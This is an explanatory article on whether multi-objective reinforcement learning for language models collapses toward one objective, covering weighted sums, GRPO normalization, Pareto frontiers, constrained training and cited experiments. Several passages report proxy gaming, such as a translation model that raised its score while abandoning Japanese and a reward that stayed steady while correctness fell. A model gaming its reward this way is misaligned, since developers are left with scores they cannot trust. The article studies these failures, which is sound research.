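# Whether multi-objective AI training collapses toward the most strongly rewarded objective

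## The claim and what would count as collapse

Multi-objective training means training one AI system to do well on several measures at once. The developer of a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, may want it to answer correctly, keep its answers short, help the person asking and refuse dangerous requests. These aims sometimes conflict. One worry is that training will then push the system toward whichever objective earns the most reward, and its performance on the others will fall.

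In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on math problems, giving it one point for a correct answer and one point for staying under a length limit. Brevity is easier to learn because the model only has to stop sooner. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its correctness dipped, but correctness later recovered. Anyone who had looked only at step 100 would have concluded that training had collapsed toward brevity. The question is when an objective recovers from such a dip.

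### Policies, rewards and training steps

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a score. It learns a policy, which Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, define as a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model fits this definition, with the prompt and the text it has written so far as the situation and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action.

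A reward is a number that scores what the model did. In each training step, the model writes several complete attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes the choices behind the good scores more probable and the choices behind the bad ones less so (Verma, 2026, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*). Training typically runs for hundreds of steps. The model learns only from differences among its own attempts and is never shown a right answer, so if every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that step.

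With several objectives, the usual procedure is to multiply each reward by a fixed weight and add up the results. This weighted sum turns many scores into one:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from the attempt's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the attempt's advantage, sets how strongly the update reinforces that attempt.

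The scores come from two main sources, one of which is human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. A one-point gap means about 73%, and a two-point gap about 88%. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher.

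The other source is a program, which can compare a math answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or count tokens. Verma points out that flattery can't raise a program's score as it can a learned judge's, but the program may still measure the wrong thing. In one of his runs, the training score held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A steady or rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the model is doing well on the intended objective.

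Most RLHF training also includes a reference-model penalty, a cost for moving away from the model's behavior before this stage of training. In the formula that both Lambert and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) give, the policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. The penalty can protect something the model already did well from a reward that would erode it. It helps less with an objective the model starts out bad at, because improving there requires the movement that the penalty discourages.

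### What "most strongly rewarded" can mean

People who say that training favors the most strongly rewarded objective could mean the one with the largest stated weight, the largest numerical range, the most frequent reward, or the reward that is easiest to earn from where the model starts. These can be four different objectives. Imagine a research assistant that answers a question in 20 steps and makes one search at each step:

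| Objective | Weight | Possible reward | Timing | Performance before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 0 or 1 | Once, at the end | 5% of attempts succeed |
| Pleasant style, scored by a reward model | 1 | −5 to 5 | Once, at the end | Average 0, standard deviation 2 |
| Well-formed searches | 1 | 0 or 0.05 | At each of 20 steps | 20% of searches succeed |
| Short answer | 1 | 0 or 1 | Once, at the end | 50% of attempts succeed |

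Correctness has the largest weight, style the largest range, well-formed searches the most frequent reward, and brevity the easiest.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) partly explains which reward steers training with GRPO. It proves that, with many attempts per task, the correlation between a reward and the advantage depends on how much that reward varies. If the rewards vary independently, the correlation is the standard deviation of the weighted reward divided by that of the total. For the imaginary assistant, this comes to about 0.95 for style, 0.24 for brevity, 0.21 for correctness and 0.04 for the searches, so correctness ranks third even though the developer gave it twice the weight of anything else.

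A reward's range matters here only through how much the reward varies among actual attempts. A reward that could run from −5 to 5 but gives every attempt a 3 has no influence. For related reasons, weights control training only loosely. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, list as a known limitation that weights do not correspond linearly to performance.

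Frequency looks unimportant in this calculation because this form of GRPO adds up each attempt's rewards before comparing attempts. A training method that credits each step separately would get 20 pieces of information about searching for every one about correctness. Rewards that come this often are called dense, and those that come rarely, for instance only on final success, are called sparse. Lambert notes that RLHF usually scores a whole response once, whereas classical reinforcement learning often scores each step. So frequency should matter less for a chatbot that answers a single question than for a system that works through a long task.

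Differences in how easy rewards are to earn are harder to remove than differences in their range. *MO-GRPO* and *GDPO* both propose dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them up, which removes the style score's advantage of scale. But if the assistant makes eight attempts at each question and succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% of the groups will contain no correct answer and so carry no information about correctness. More than 99% of groups will include both a short answer and a long one. The opening case isolates the effect of ease rather well. Correctness and length had equal weights, and each reward was 0 or 1 and came once per response, so ease is the remaining explanation for brevity's early lead.

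*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an easy objective can keep substantial influence under fixed weights even when its reward is near the maximum, as long as that reward still varies within groups of attempts. Training then continues to favor or penalize attempts based on a nearly solved objective while the harder one still needs improvement.

### Trade-off, dominance, neglect and collapse

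A low score on one objective may be what the developer asked for. Felten and colleagues describe the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front, as the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, so choosing any point on it means giving something up. An intended trade-off is a loss of this kind that is consistent with the developer's stated weights, limits or priorities. For example, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) combined specialist models under the rule that conciseness should not improve at the cost of correctness. In their setting with two specialists, the combined model kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality, by their point estimates, and 46.9% of the available gain in conciseness. The smaller gain in conciseness is not a failure, because the rule gave priority to correctness.

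The frontier also provides a way to test whether a policy's weakness on one objective is a necessary trade-off. As *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) explains, a policy that maximizes a weighted sum with positive weights cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. If someone finds a second policy, within reach of the same model, that does better on the weak objective and no worse on the rest, then the first policy did not need to be weak there to do as well on the others.

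In temporary dominance, as in the opening case, one objective improves first while another stalls or falls and later recovers. Identifying this pattern requires the whole training curve, because a single measurement cannot show whether the stall or decline is temporary. If a developer stops training before the second objective recovers, the shortfall becomes permanent.

Lasting neglect means that an objective ends training clearly below the level that the stated weights or limits were meant to secure. This is easy to check when the developer set an explicit limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents a form of constrained training that maximizes a primary objective while keeping secondary ones above set lower bounds. A secondary objective is neglected in this setup if its final score is below its bound and not recovering. Neglect is harder to judge when the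 developer set only weights, because a weight doesn't specify the level an objective should reach.

The translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues shows how murky. They trained three small models to turn English into easily readable Japanese, adding one score for accuracy to another for readability. With ordinary GRPO, the model built on Meta's Llama raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. An AI judge preferred its output to that of the untrained model only 35.6% of the time. Their corrected method reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy, with a preference rate of 68.8%. (The other two models also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still favored them over their starting points.)

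For the Llama model, however, GRPO has the higher total score, 1.50 to 1.35, even though its translator had abandoned Japanese. So the neglect here doesn't show that training failed to maximize its score. The score poorly reflected what the developers wanted, and a better optimizer would not have helped.

Collapse is the extreme case of lasting neglect, in which an objective falls to or near its floor. Liu and colleagues report one in an experiment on tool calling, where a model has to request the right software function in the right format. They scored correctness from −3 to 3 and format as 0 or 1. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the share of correctly formatted outputs ended at 0%, averaged over five runs. Ordinary GRPO with the same rewards reached 76%. The model had started below 5%, so the result counts as a collapse because of the gap from 76%, not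 the drop from its starting point. Liu and colleagues suggest unstable training as the cause and do not attribute the collapse to the unequal reward ranges.

Scores can also hide a collapse. In the example Ichihara and colleagues give, the GRPO model was asked for Japanese but produced a simplified English sentence. That sentence still scored 0.57 on the accuracy measure, compared with 0.69 for an actual Japanese translation. Detecting such a collapse requires reading the output, or at least applying a measure that wasn't used in training.

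In papers on GRPO, "collapse" often refers more narrowly to different combinations of rewards receiving the same advantage. For example, if a model makes two attempts and the first earns no reward, GRPO assigns them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or two. This loss of information about the rewards may contribute to an objective's collapse, but it can also occur when no objective collapses.

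### The comparison with organizations

The claim to be tested is that multi-objective AI training collapses toward its most strongly rewarded objective. It is based on an analogy with organizations that pursue both profit and a social mission, such as a lender that exists to serve the poor but must also cover its costs. Revenue arrives constantly and is easy to count, while social benefit is slow and hard to measure, so the organization may slide toward its commercial side, which researchers call mission drift. AI training is said to have the same structure but to be worse, because an AI system in training supposedly lacks the safeguards available to an organization, which can hire people who care about the neglected mission, build an identity around both missions, and give a board member the power to defend the weaker one.

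If its assumptions hold, theory can show which outcome a weighted sum or a limit selects and which objective should move first, but it can't guarantee that a real training run will reach that outcome. Controlled experiments provide the best evidence about causes because researchers can change one weight or one formula and observe the effect. However, the models tend to be small and the repetitions few. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained each configuration once in their main mathematical comparisons. Reports from deployed systems cover the models people use, but developers decide what to disclose, and Lambert observes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. The organizational analogy is the weakest evidence. It can suggest a mechanism or a safeguard to look for, but researchers still have to check whether AI training contains it.

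## Theory of the end point: what a weighted sum or a constraint selects

Training can leave one objective at zero even if it finds the policy with the highest possible score. This depends on how the developer combines the objectives and which trade-offs the model can achieve.

Imagine a chatbot that gets questions about medication doses. It could answer every question in full, refuse every question, or answer cautiously and leave out the riskiest details. Suppose the three policies earn these average rewards per answer:

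| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | 10 | 0 |
| Refusals | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious answers | 4 | 4 |

All three are on the trade-off frontier, because switching from one to another always makes the chatbot either less helpful or less harmless.

### What a weighted sum selects

Let helpfulness have weight $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$. Full answers score $10w$, refusals score $10(1-w)$, and cautious answers score 4 at every weight. The larger of $10w$ and $10(1-w)$ is always at least 5, so cautious answers never win, whatever the weights. A developer who sets equal weights to get a balance gets a tie between full answers and refusals, each of which leaves one objective at zero.

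If cautious answers earned (6, 6) instead, they would score 6 at every weight. That beats full answers when $w$ is below 0.6 and refusals when $w$ is above 0.4, so any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 selects cautious answers.

The two cases differ because the cautious policy lies outside the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) when it scores (6, 6), and inside it when it scores (4, 4). Outcomes with the same weighted score form a straight line, and maximizing the score means moving that line as far outward as possible while it still touches an achievable outcome. The line can end up touching parts of the frontier that bulge outward, but never parts that cave inward, which researchers call concave.

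*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) showed the effect on an artificial problem with a concave frontier. A hundred runs with random weights failed to cover the concave part. The paper's method, which confines each run to a different region of the frontier, found widely spread trade-offs in 10 runs.

Even when a weighted sum can select a compromise, a small change in the weights can cause a large change in the outcome. In the (6, 6) version of the example, raising $w$ from 0.59 to 0.61 moves the outcome from (6, 6) to (10, 0). *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) lists such jumps among the practical problems of linear methods.

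Suppose instead that the frontier is rounder, and the chatbot can reach every point on a quarter circle of radius 10. Equal weights would select about (7.1, 7.1), a helpfulness weight of 0.6 would select (8.3, 5.5), and a weight of 0.9 would select (9.9, 1.1). The objective with the larger weight always scores higher, but the other declines gradually. Unequal weights therefore cause collapse at the optimum only if the frontier is also straight, concave or sharply cornered, and a developer usually doesn't know its shape in advance.

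### Mixing policies at random

A language model can choose its behavior at random. If the chatbot answers in full half the time and refuses the other half, it averages (5, 5), which is better on both objectives than the (4, 4) from cautious answers. Once such mixing is possible, the cautious policy is no longer on the frontier. But each person still gets either the risky details or a refusal, so each response serves only one objective.

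Mixing fills in the concave parts of the frontier. If a model follows one policy with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, its average rewards are

$$p\,v + (1-p)\,v'$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the two policies' average rewards. As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, this traces the straight line between them. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, which is the definition of a convex set.

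Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove a stronger result for problems with finitely many situations and actions. If policies can randomize freely, the achievable averages form a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides and corners), and every policy on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. Otherwise, a weighted sum may fail to select some frontier policies, as it did with the cautious answers.

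This does little for a developer who wants a particular balance, because a linear score on a flat-sided shape always has a maximum at a corner. In the chatbot example, any $w$ above 0.5 selects full answers and any $w$ below 0.5 selects refusals. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two scores 5, so the score does not steer training toward (5, 5) rather than (10, 0). Qiu and colleagues make the same point with two actions that return (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2).

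Here a harmlessness weight of 0.49 has the same result as a weight of zero. This is the strongest support from end-point theory for the claim that training collapses toward the most strongly rewarded objective.

### Alternatives to the weighted sum

Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) replaces the sum with a measure of the worst shortfall. The developer finds the best value each objective could reach alone, and training then minimizes the largest weighted distance from those values:

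$$\max_i \; w_i\,(v_i^{\text{best}} - v_i)$$

In the chatbot example, the best value for each objective is 10. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for full answers and for refusals but 3 for cautious answers, so the Chebyshev rule selects cautious answers, which no weighted sum could select. The rule also gives finer control when mixing is possible. A helpfulness weight of 0.7 selects the mixture that averages (7, 3), and 0.6 selects (6, 4). Qiu and colleagues recommend the method for this reason, although they note that some of its solutions can be weak, meaning that one objective could still improve without making the others worse.

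A lexicographic rule ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. If harmlessness has strict priority, the chatbot refuses everything, because refusals score 10 on harmlessness, cautious answers score 4, and helpfulness only breaks ties. Dornheim describes thresholded lexicographic ordering, in which improvement beyond a set threshold no longer counts. With a harmlessness threshold of 4, refusals and cautious answers tie on harmlessness, so the chatbot gives cautious answers because they are more helpful. A standard implementation of this method works only for tasks of limited length in which the thresholded rewards arrive at the end.

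With nonlinear rules like these, the developer must choose between scoring the average outcome and averaging the scores of individual outcomes. The coin-flipping chatbot averages (5, 5), so its average outcome has a Chebyshev shortfall of 2.5, which is better than the cautious policy's 3. But each of its answers has a shortfall of 5, so its average shortfall per answer is 5, and the cautious policy does better. A developer who wants every answer to be balanced should apply the nonlinear rule to each answer. A weighted sum gives the same result either way, so it gives the same score to a balanced answer and to an alternation between extremes with the same average.

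Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared linear and Chebyshev scoring on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine seeks treasure on a grid. More distant treasures are worth more, but each step carries a one-point penalty. Their version has a concave frontier with 10 solutions. They trained a simple learning method with each kind of score at 11 weight settings, for 400,000 steps per setting, and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They also ran Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of non-dominated options as it learns instead of reducing the rewards to one number.

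| Method | Frontier solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True frontier | 10 | 801.84 |

The linear method found only the nearest treasure and the most valuable one, as the geometry predicts. Hypervolume, a common measure of how much of the outcome space the discovered solutions cover, barely reflects this problem, since the linear method reached 97% of the maximum while missing every intermediate trade-off.

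Qiu and colleagues prove that Chebyshev scoring can reach the whole frontier even without mixing, so geometry can't explain why it found only three solutions in Shah and Jeewa's experiment. The proof assumes exact optimization over all positive weights, whereas Shah and Jeewa used 11 settings and an imperfect learner. They saw both scoring methods find some solutions during training and then lose them. Another likely reason, given by Dornheim, is that standard value learning assumes that scores add up from step to step, and nonlinear scores don't.

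The ranking also reversed in a second environment, Four-Room, where an agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true frontier is unknown. With 64 weight settings, linear scoring found 12 solutions and Chebyshev scoring found 9, according to the results table (the paper's text gives 14 and 11). Shah and Jeewa couldn't run Pareto Q-learning there because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and Four-Room has too many. A language model has far more, so Pareto Q-learning, which did best on Deep Sea Treasure, can't be used for chatbots in this form.

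### How the reference-model penalty changes the optimum

The reference-model penalty softens the jumps between corners. For a single prompt, let $R(y)$ be the weighted reward of response $y$. Setting the derivative of the penalized reward with respect to each response's probability to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)}{Z}$$

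where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty and $Z$ is whatever number makes the total 1. The best policy takes the earlier model's probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

Suppose the chatbot starts out equally likely to give a full answer, a refusal or a cautious answer, and the two objectives have equal weights. The weighted rewards are 5, 5 and 4. The cautious answer keeps a probability of about 15.5% at $\beta = 1$ and about 0.002% at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty determines how much probability lower-scoring responses keep, but it doesn't change which responses score highest.

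The penalty also makes the policy change more gradually as the weights change. With $w = 0.51$ and no penalty, the chatbot always answers in full. At $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 88% of the time, and at $\beta = 1$ only 46%. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two developers who use the same ratio of weights can get very different policies if their rewards are on different scales.

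A favorable starting point helps if the penalty is strong enough. If the chatbot initially gives cautious answers 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the penalized optimum at $\beta = 1$ still has about 77% cautious answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ their share drops to about 0.04%.

### A limit as a weight that moves

A developer who knows what level an objective should reach can require that level directly. Suppose the chatbot must be as helpful as possible while scoring at least 4 on harmlessness. If it can't mix policies, only refusals and cautious answers meet the requirement. Cautious answers are more helpful, so it chooses those and scores (4, 4). If it can mix policies, the best choice is to give full answers 60% of the time and refuse the other 40%, which averages (6, 4).

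To train for this, the developer can turn the limit into a reward with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. Let $H(\pi)$ be helpfulness and $S(\pi)$ harmlessness. The combined score is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = H(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(S(\pi) - 4\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the $-4\lambda$ is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximizes $H + \lambda S$. That is an ordinary weighted sum with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and $\lambda$ on harmlessness. After each policy update, the training program adjusts the multiplier:

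$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(4 - S(\pi))\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The weight on harmlessness rises when the chatbot falls short of the limit and falls when the chatbot exceeds it. If the chatbot would meet the limit without this weight, the weight falls to zero. Safe RLHF, a method for training a helpful chatbot under a limit on harm, uses a multiplier in this way. Lin and colleagues similarly derived that, for networks trained on several tasks, confining a run to one region of the frontier amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights change at every step.

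A moving weight can correct neglect that a fixed weight would leave alone, but it may never settle. With a step size of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.5, the example goes through this cycle:

| Update | Multiplier | Highest-scoring policy | Harmlessness | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Full answers | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | Full answers | 0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | Refusals | 10 | −0.6 |
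| 4 | 0.7 | Full answers | 0 | +0.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | Refusals | 10 | −0.6 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.5 and the cycle repeats. Over the five updates, the chatbot averages (6, 4), which is the mixed solution. But if the developer stops training and releases the latest version, that version will either answer everything or refuse everything. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* lists weak enforcement of limits and unstable oscillation as common problems with multiplier methods.

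The cycle also never visits cautious answers, even though they solve the problem when mixing is ruled out. Changing the multiplier only changes the weights, and no weights select (4, 4). The example therefore has a duality gap. The multiplier method gives 6 as the best helpfulness within the limit, but the best single policy that meets the limit achieves 4. Mixing closes the gap because it makes 6 achievable.

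Adding the reference-model penalty can stop the oscillation. With $\beta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, a multiplier of about 0.96 meets the limit exactly. The chatbot then gives full answers about 56% of the time, refusals 37% and cautious answers 6%, and it averages roughly (5.9, 4). This policy is stable, but it still mostly mixes full answers and refusals.

If the developer requires a harmlessness of 11 but no policy can exceed 10, the chatbot will refuse everything and still fall short. Helpfulness will drop to zero, and the multiplier will keep rising. A limit of 10 is achievable, but it also reduces helpfulness to zero because only constant refusal meets it. A limit protects the objective it applies to but may sacrifice the one being maximized. Setting minimums for both objectives would prevent this only if some policy can meet them together. No mixture in the example reaches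 6 on both, so if both minimums were 6, both multipliers would grow without end.

Even a limit that the chatbot meets may offer less protection than it seems to. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* defines its limits on long-run average costs, so good episodes can offset bad ones. The (6, 4) mixture meets its limit although 60% of its answers score zero on harmlessness. Requiring every answer to score at least 4 on harmlessness would rule out full answers and lead to the cautious policy, which would lower average helpfulness by two points.

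The choice of prompts matters for a similar reason. Suppose 90% of the training questions are so innocuous that any answer scores 10 on harmlessness. The chatbot could then score zero on all the dangerous ones and still average 9. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate minimum score for dangerous questions.

### Objectives left out of the reward

A weighted sum and a constraint both require someone to name the objectives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to things people care about when the objectives omit them.

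In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Raising any attribute uses up some of a shared resource budget, so the attributes cannot improve without limit. Each attribute also has a minimum value. An AI system maximizes a reward that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could earn more reward by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so the state would not be final.

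Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation service that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Say the service starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), for a total value of 16. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, the service might first improve to (5, 5, 5, 5), for a total of 20, the highest possible. But it can still increase its reward, so it will continue to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), for a total of 14.1, which is worse than where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own calculations, the total eventually dropped below its starting value whichever two attributes they rewarded.

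They acknowledge that an omitted attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which total value can fall below any chosen level. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the achievable outcomes above any given value must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, the second condition means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. This can hold when each attribute has diminishing returns or takes increasing resources to improve.

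The result depends heavily on the shared budget and on complete optimization. If clearer explanations also make a chatbot's answers more accurate, rewarding clarity may improve accuracy even though nobody scored it. A short training run or a strong reference-model penalty may also keep the omitted attribute from falling very far. The theorem is therefore a reason for concern about sustained optimization when objectives compete, but it doesn't imply that every unmeasured quality of a language model will vanish.

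Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first holds the omitted attributes constant while the system improves the rest, which is hard when nobody has a complete list of them. The second revises the reward as the situation changes. At each revision, the human rewards the attributes that currently offer the most value per unit of resource. If the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, each round improves total value until the most valuable attributes are about equally worth improving.

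Combining the two remedies produces the best possible outcome in their model. At each stage, the system trades off only the attributes with the highest and lowest value per unit of resource. This requires the human to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, which is a demanding assumption. Still, a developer could approximate this by pausing training, testing for qualities that the reward omits, and adding to the reward any that have declined.

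### Whether one number is enough

The problems with weighted sums have contributed to a wider dispute about whether a single number can represent everything an intelligent system should pursue. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. Course slides from McGill University (2022) present this alongside the older reward hypothesis, which treats all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time.

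Silver and colleagues argue that a single reward number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard explicitly multi-objective learning as a special case, which they expect a solution to the general problem to cover.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that this gets the relationship backward. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists also handle single rewards, but not vice versa. They add that weighted sums miss solutions in concave regions and that no single number can represent a lexicographic priority.

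Both technical objections are narrower than they first appear. A single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the chatbot's reward for each answer were the lower of its two scores, full answers and refusals would earn 0 and cautious answers would earn 4, so this single reward would select the balanced policy. This works because the chatbot is scored once per answer. In a task with many steps, the lower of two totals generally can't be written as a sum of per-step rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

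A single number cannot represent lexicographic priorities when outcomes vary continuously, because no finite weight makes every tiny gain in the higher-priority objective outweigh any gain in the other. But if the number of possible outcomes is finite, a large enough weight on the higher-priority objective produces the same ranking.

Vamplew and colleagues' argument about lost information is harder to answer. At equal weights, full answers and refusals both give the chatbot a total reward of 5, so which objective was served can't be determined from the total alone, either by the learner or by a developer. If priorities change, a learner that received only the total has to collect new experience, whereas one that tracked both rewards could adjust much faster. Separate records would also let a developer see that an objective was declining and identify the trade-off responsible. A developer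 can keep these records and still use the weighted sum to update the policy.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence from nature can also be read both ways. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet it produced animals that pursue food, water, safety and company through partly separate systems. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an artificial system trained on one reward might develop several internal objectives in the same way, but argue that building them in is more practical.

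Vamplew and colleagues also claim that systems with several explicit objectives would be safer. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that becomes intelligent by collecting round pebbles for reward, and Vamplew and colleagues point out that this agent closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They propose a cycle in which people review a system's behavior, change its priorities and add objectives they had overlooked. Adding objectives is the essential step, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to any reward that increases with the listed attributes, whether it is a weighted sum or something more elaborate. Any attribute still missing from the list remains unprotected.

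## Theory of the learning path: why an easier reward can be learned first

Even when the best policy does well on every objective, a model may learn one of them long before another. How fast it learns an objective also depends on how often its attempts already succeed, so the stated weights alone do not determine the order.

### How the success rate affects learning speed

Take a reward that pays 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and suppose that one adjustable number $\theta$ determines the success rate $p$:

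$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

At $\theta = 0$ half of the attempts pass, and at $\theta = -3.9$ only 2% do. If the reward has weight $w$, its expected value is $wp$. The gradient, which is the rate at which this value rises as $\theta$ increases, is

$$w\,\frac{dp}{d\theta} = w\,\frac{e^{-\theta}}{(1+e^{-\theta})^2} = w\,p(1-p)$$

Each training update moves $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient. Suppose a model gets 2% of its answers right and puts 50% of them in the required format. With equal weights, the gradient is 0.0196 for correctness and 0.25 for format, so the update is about 13 times as large for format. A small change in $\theta$ changes the success rate $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times that amount, so the format rate at first rises about 160 times as fast as the correctness rate.

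The factor $1-p$ appears because a model that nearly always passes has little left to gain. The factor $p$ appears because reinforcement learning gathers data from the model's own attempts, so a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares this with supervised learning, in which the model sees the right answer every time and only the factor $1-p$ remains. The factors would then be 0.98 for correctness and 0.5 for format, so correctness would get the larger push.

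If separate parameters control the two success rates and the step size is 0.1, equal weights produce roughly this course:

| Updates | Well formatted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 130 | 90% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 96% | 4.6% |
| 500 | 98% | 19% |
| 570 | 98% | 51% |
| 700 | 98% | 90% |

Here, a reward is "easier" if the model earns it more often at the start of training, even if a person would find it harder. In Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, a small model learned to call the right software tools before it learned the required output format. Before training, about 0.2% of its answers on their benchmark had the right format, while 7% made the right call.

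### How large a weight would have to be

The variance of a pass-or-fail reward is also $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0196 for correctness and 0.25 for format. If the two rewards are independent and equally weighted, the variance of their sum is 0.2696, and format supplies about 93% of it. By Ichihara and colleagues' correlation theorem, the advantage then has a correlation of 0.96 with format and 0.27 with correctness.

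A fixed weight can balance the two objectives at one moment in training, but not throughout. Multiplying a reward by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$, so correctness needs a weight of about 3.6 to match the variance of format. But its gradient would still be only 0.07, against 0.25 for format. Equal gradients require a weight of about 12.8, which soon becomes far too large. The model would reach 90% correctness after about 55 updates, while format was still well below 90%. With both success rates at 50%, the gradient for correctness would be almost 13 times the gradient for format.

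The figures also change if the rewards are related. If a grading program can read only well-formatted answers, every answer it marks correct is also well formatted. The correlation between correctness and the advantage then rises from 0.27 to 0.39, because reinforcing good format also reinforces correct attempts.

Variance can also come from noise, which gives the model nothing useful to learn. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 actions, each with a hidden quality that three rewards measured with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the noisiest reward from the middle one, which put those two in conflict. GRPO failed to learn the two less noisy rewards or learned them slowly, although the least noisy was by far the most accurate measure of quality.

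*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in a language model trained on two rewards computed from its own output. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed, and the other measured how confident the model was in each token. When the researchers added the rewards before normalizing, the confidence reward dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten.

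### Why the lead should fade, and when it might not

As format improves, its gradient shrinks. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to 0.09 at 90% and 0.0196 at 98%, which is the value correctness started with. Once format's success rate passes 98%, correctness has the larger gradient even if it has not improved at all. This simple model therefore predicts that format dominates only temporarily.

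The prediction fails if the model stops exploring. At a 2% success rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer. If training on format lowers the success rate to 0.1%, only about 0.8% of groups do, and at zero there are no correct answers to reinforce. Training can quickly reduce entropy, a measure of how varied a model's output is. Joarder and colleagues cite research by Cui and colleagues in which about 94% of the decline in entropy came in the earliest steps. When Joarder and colleagues rewarded confidence alone, their model ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens.

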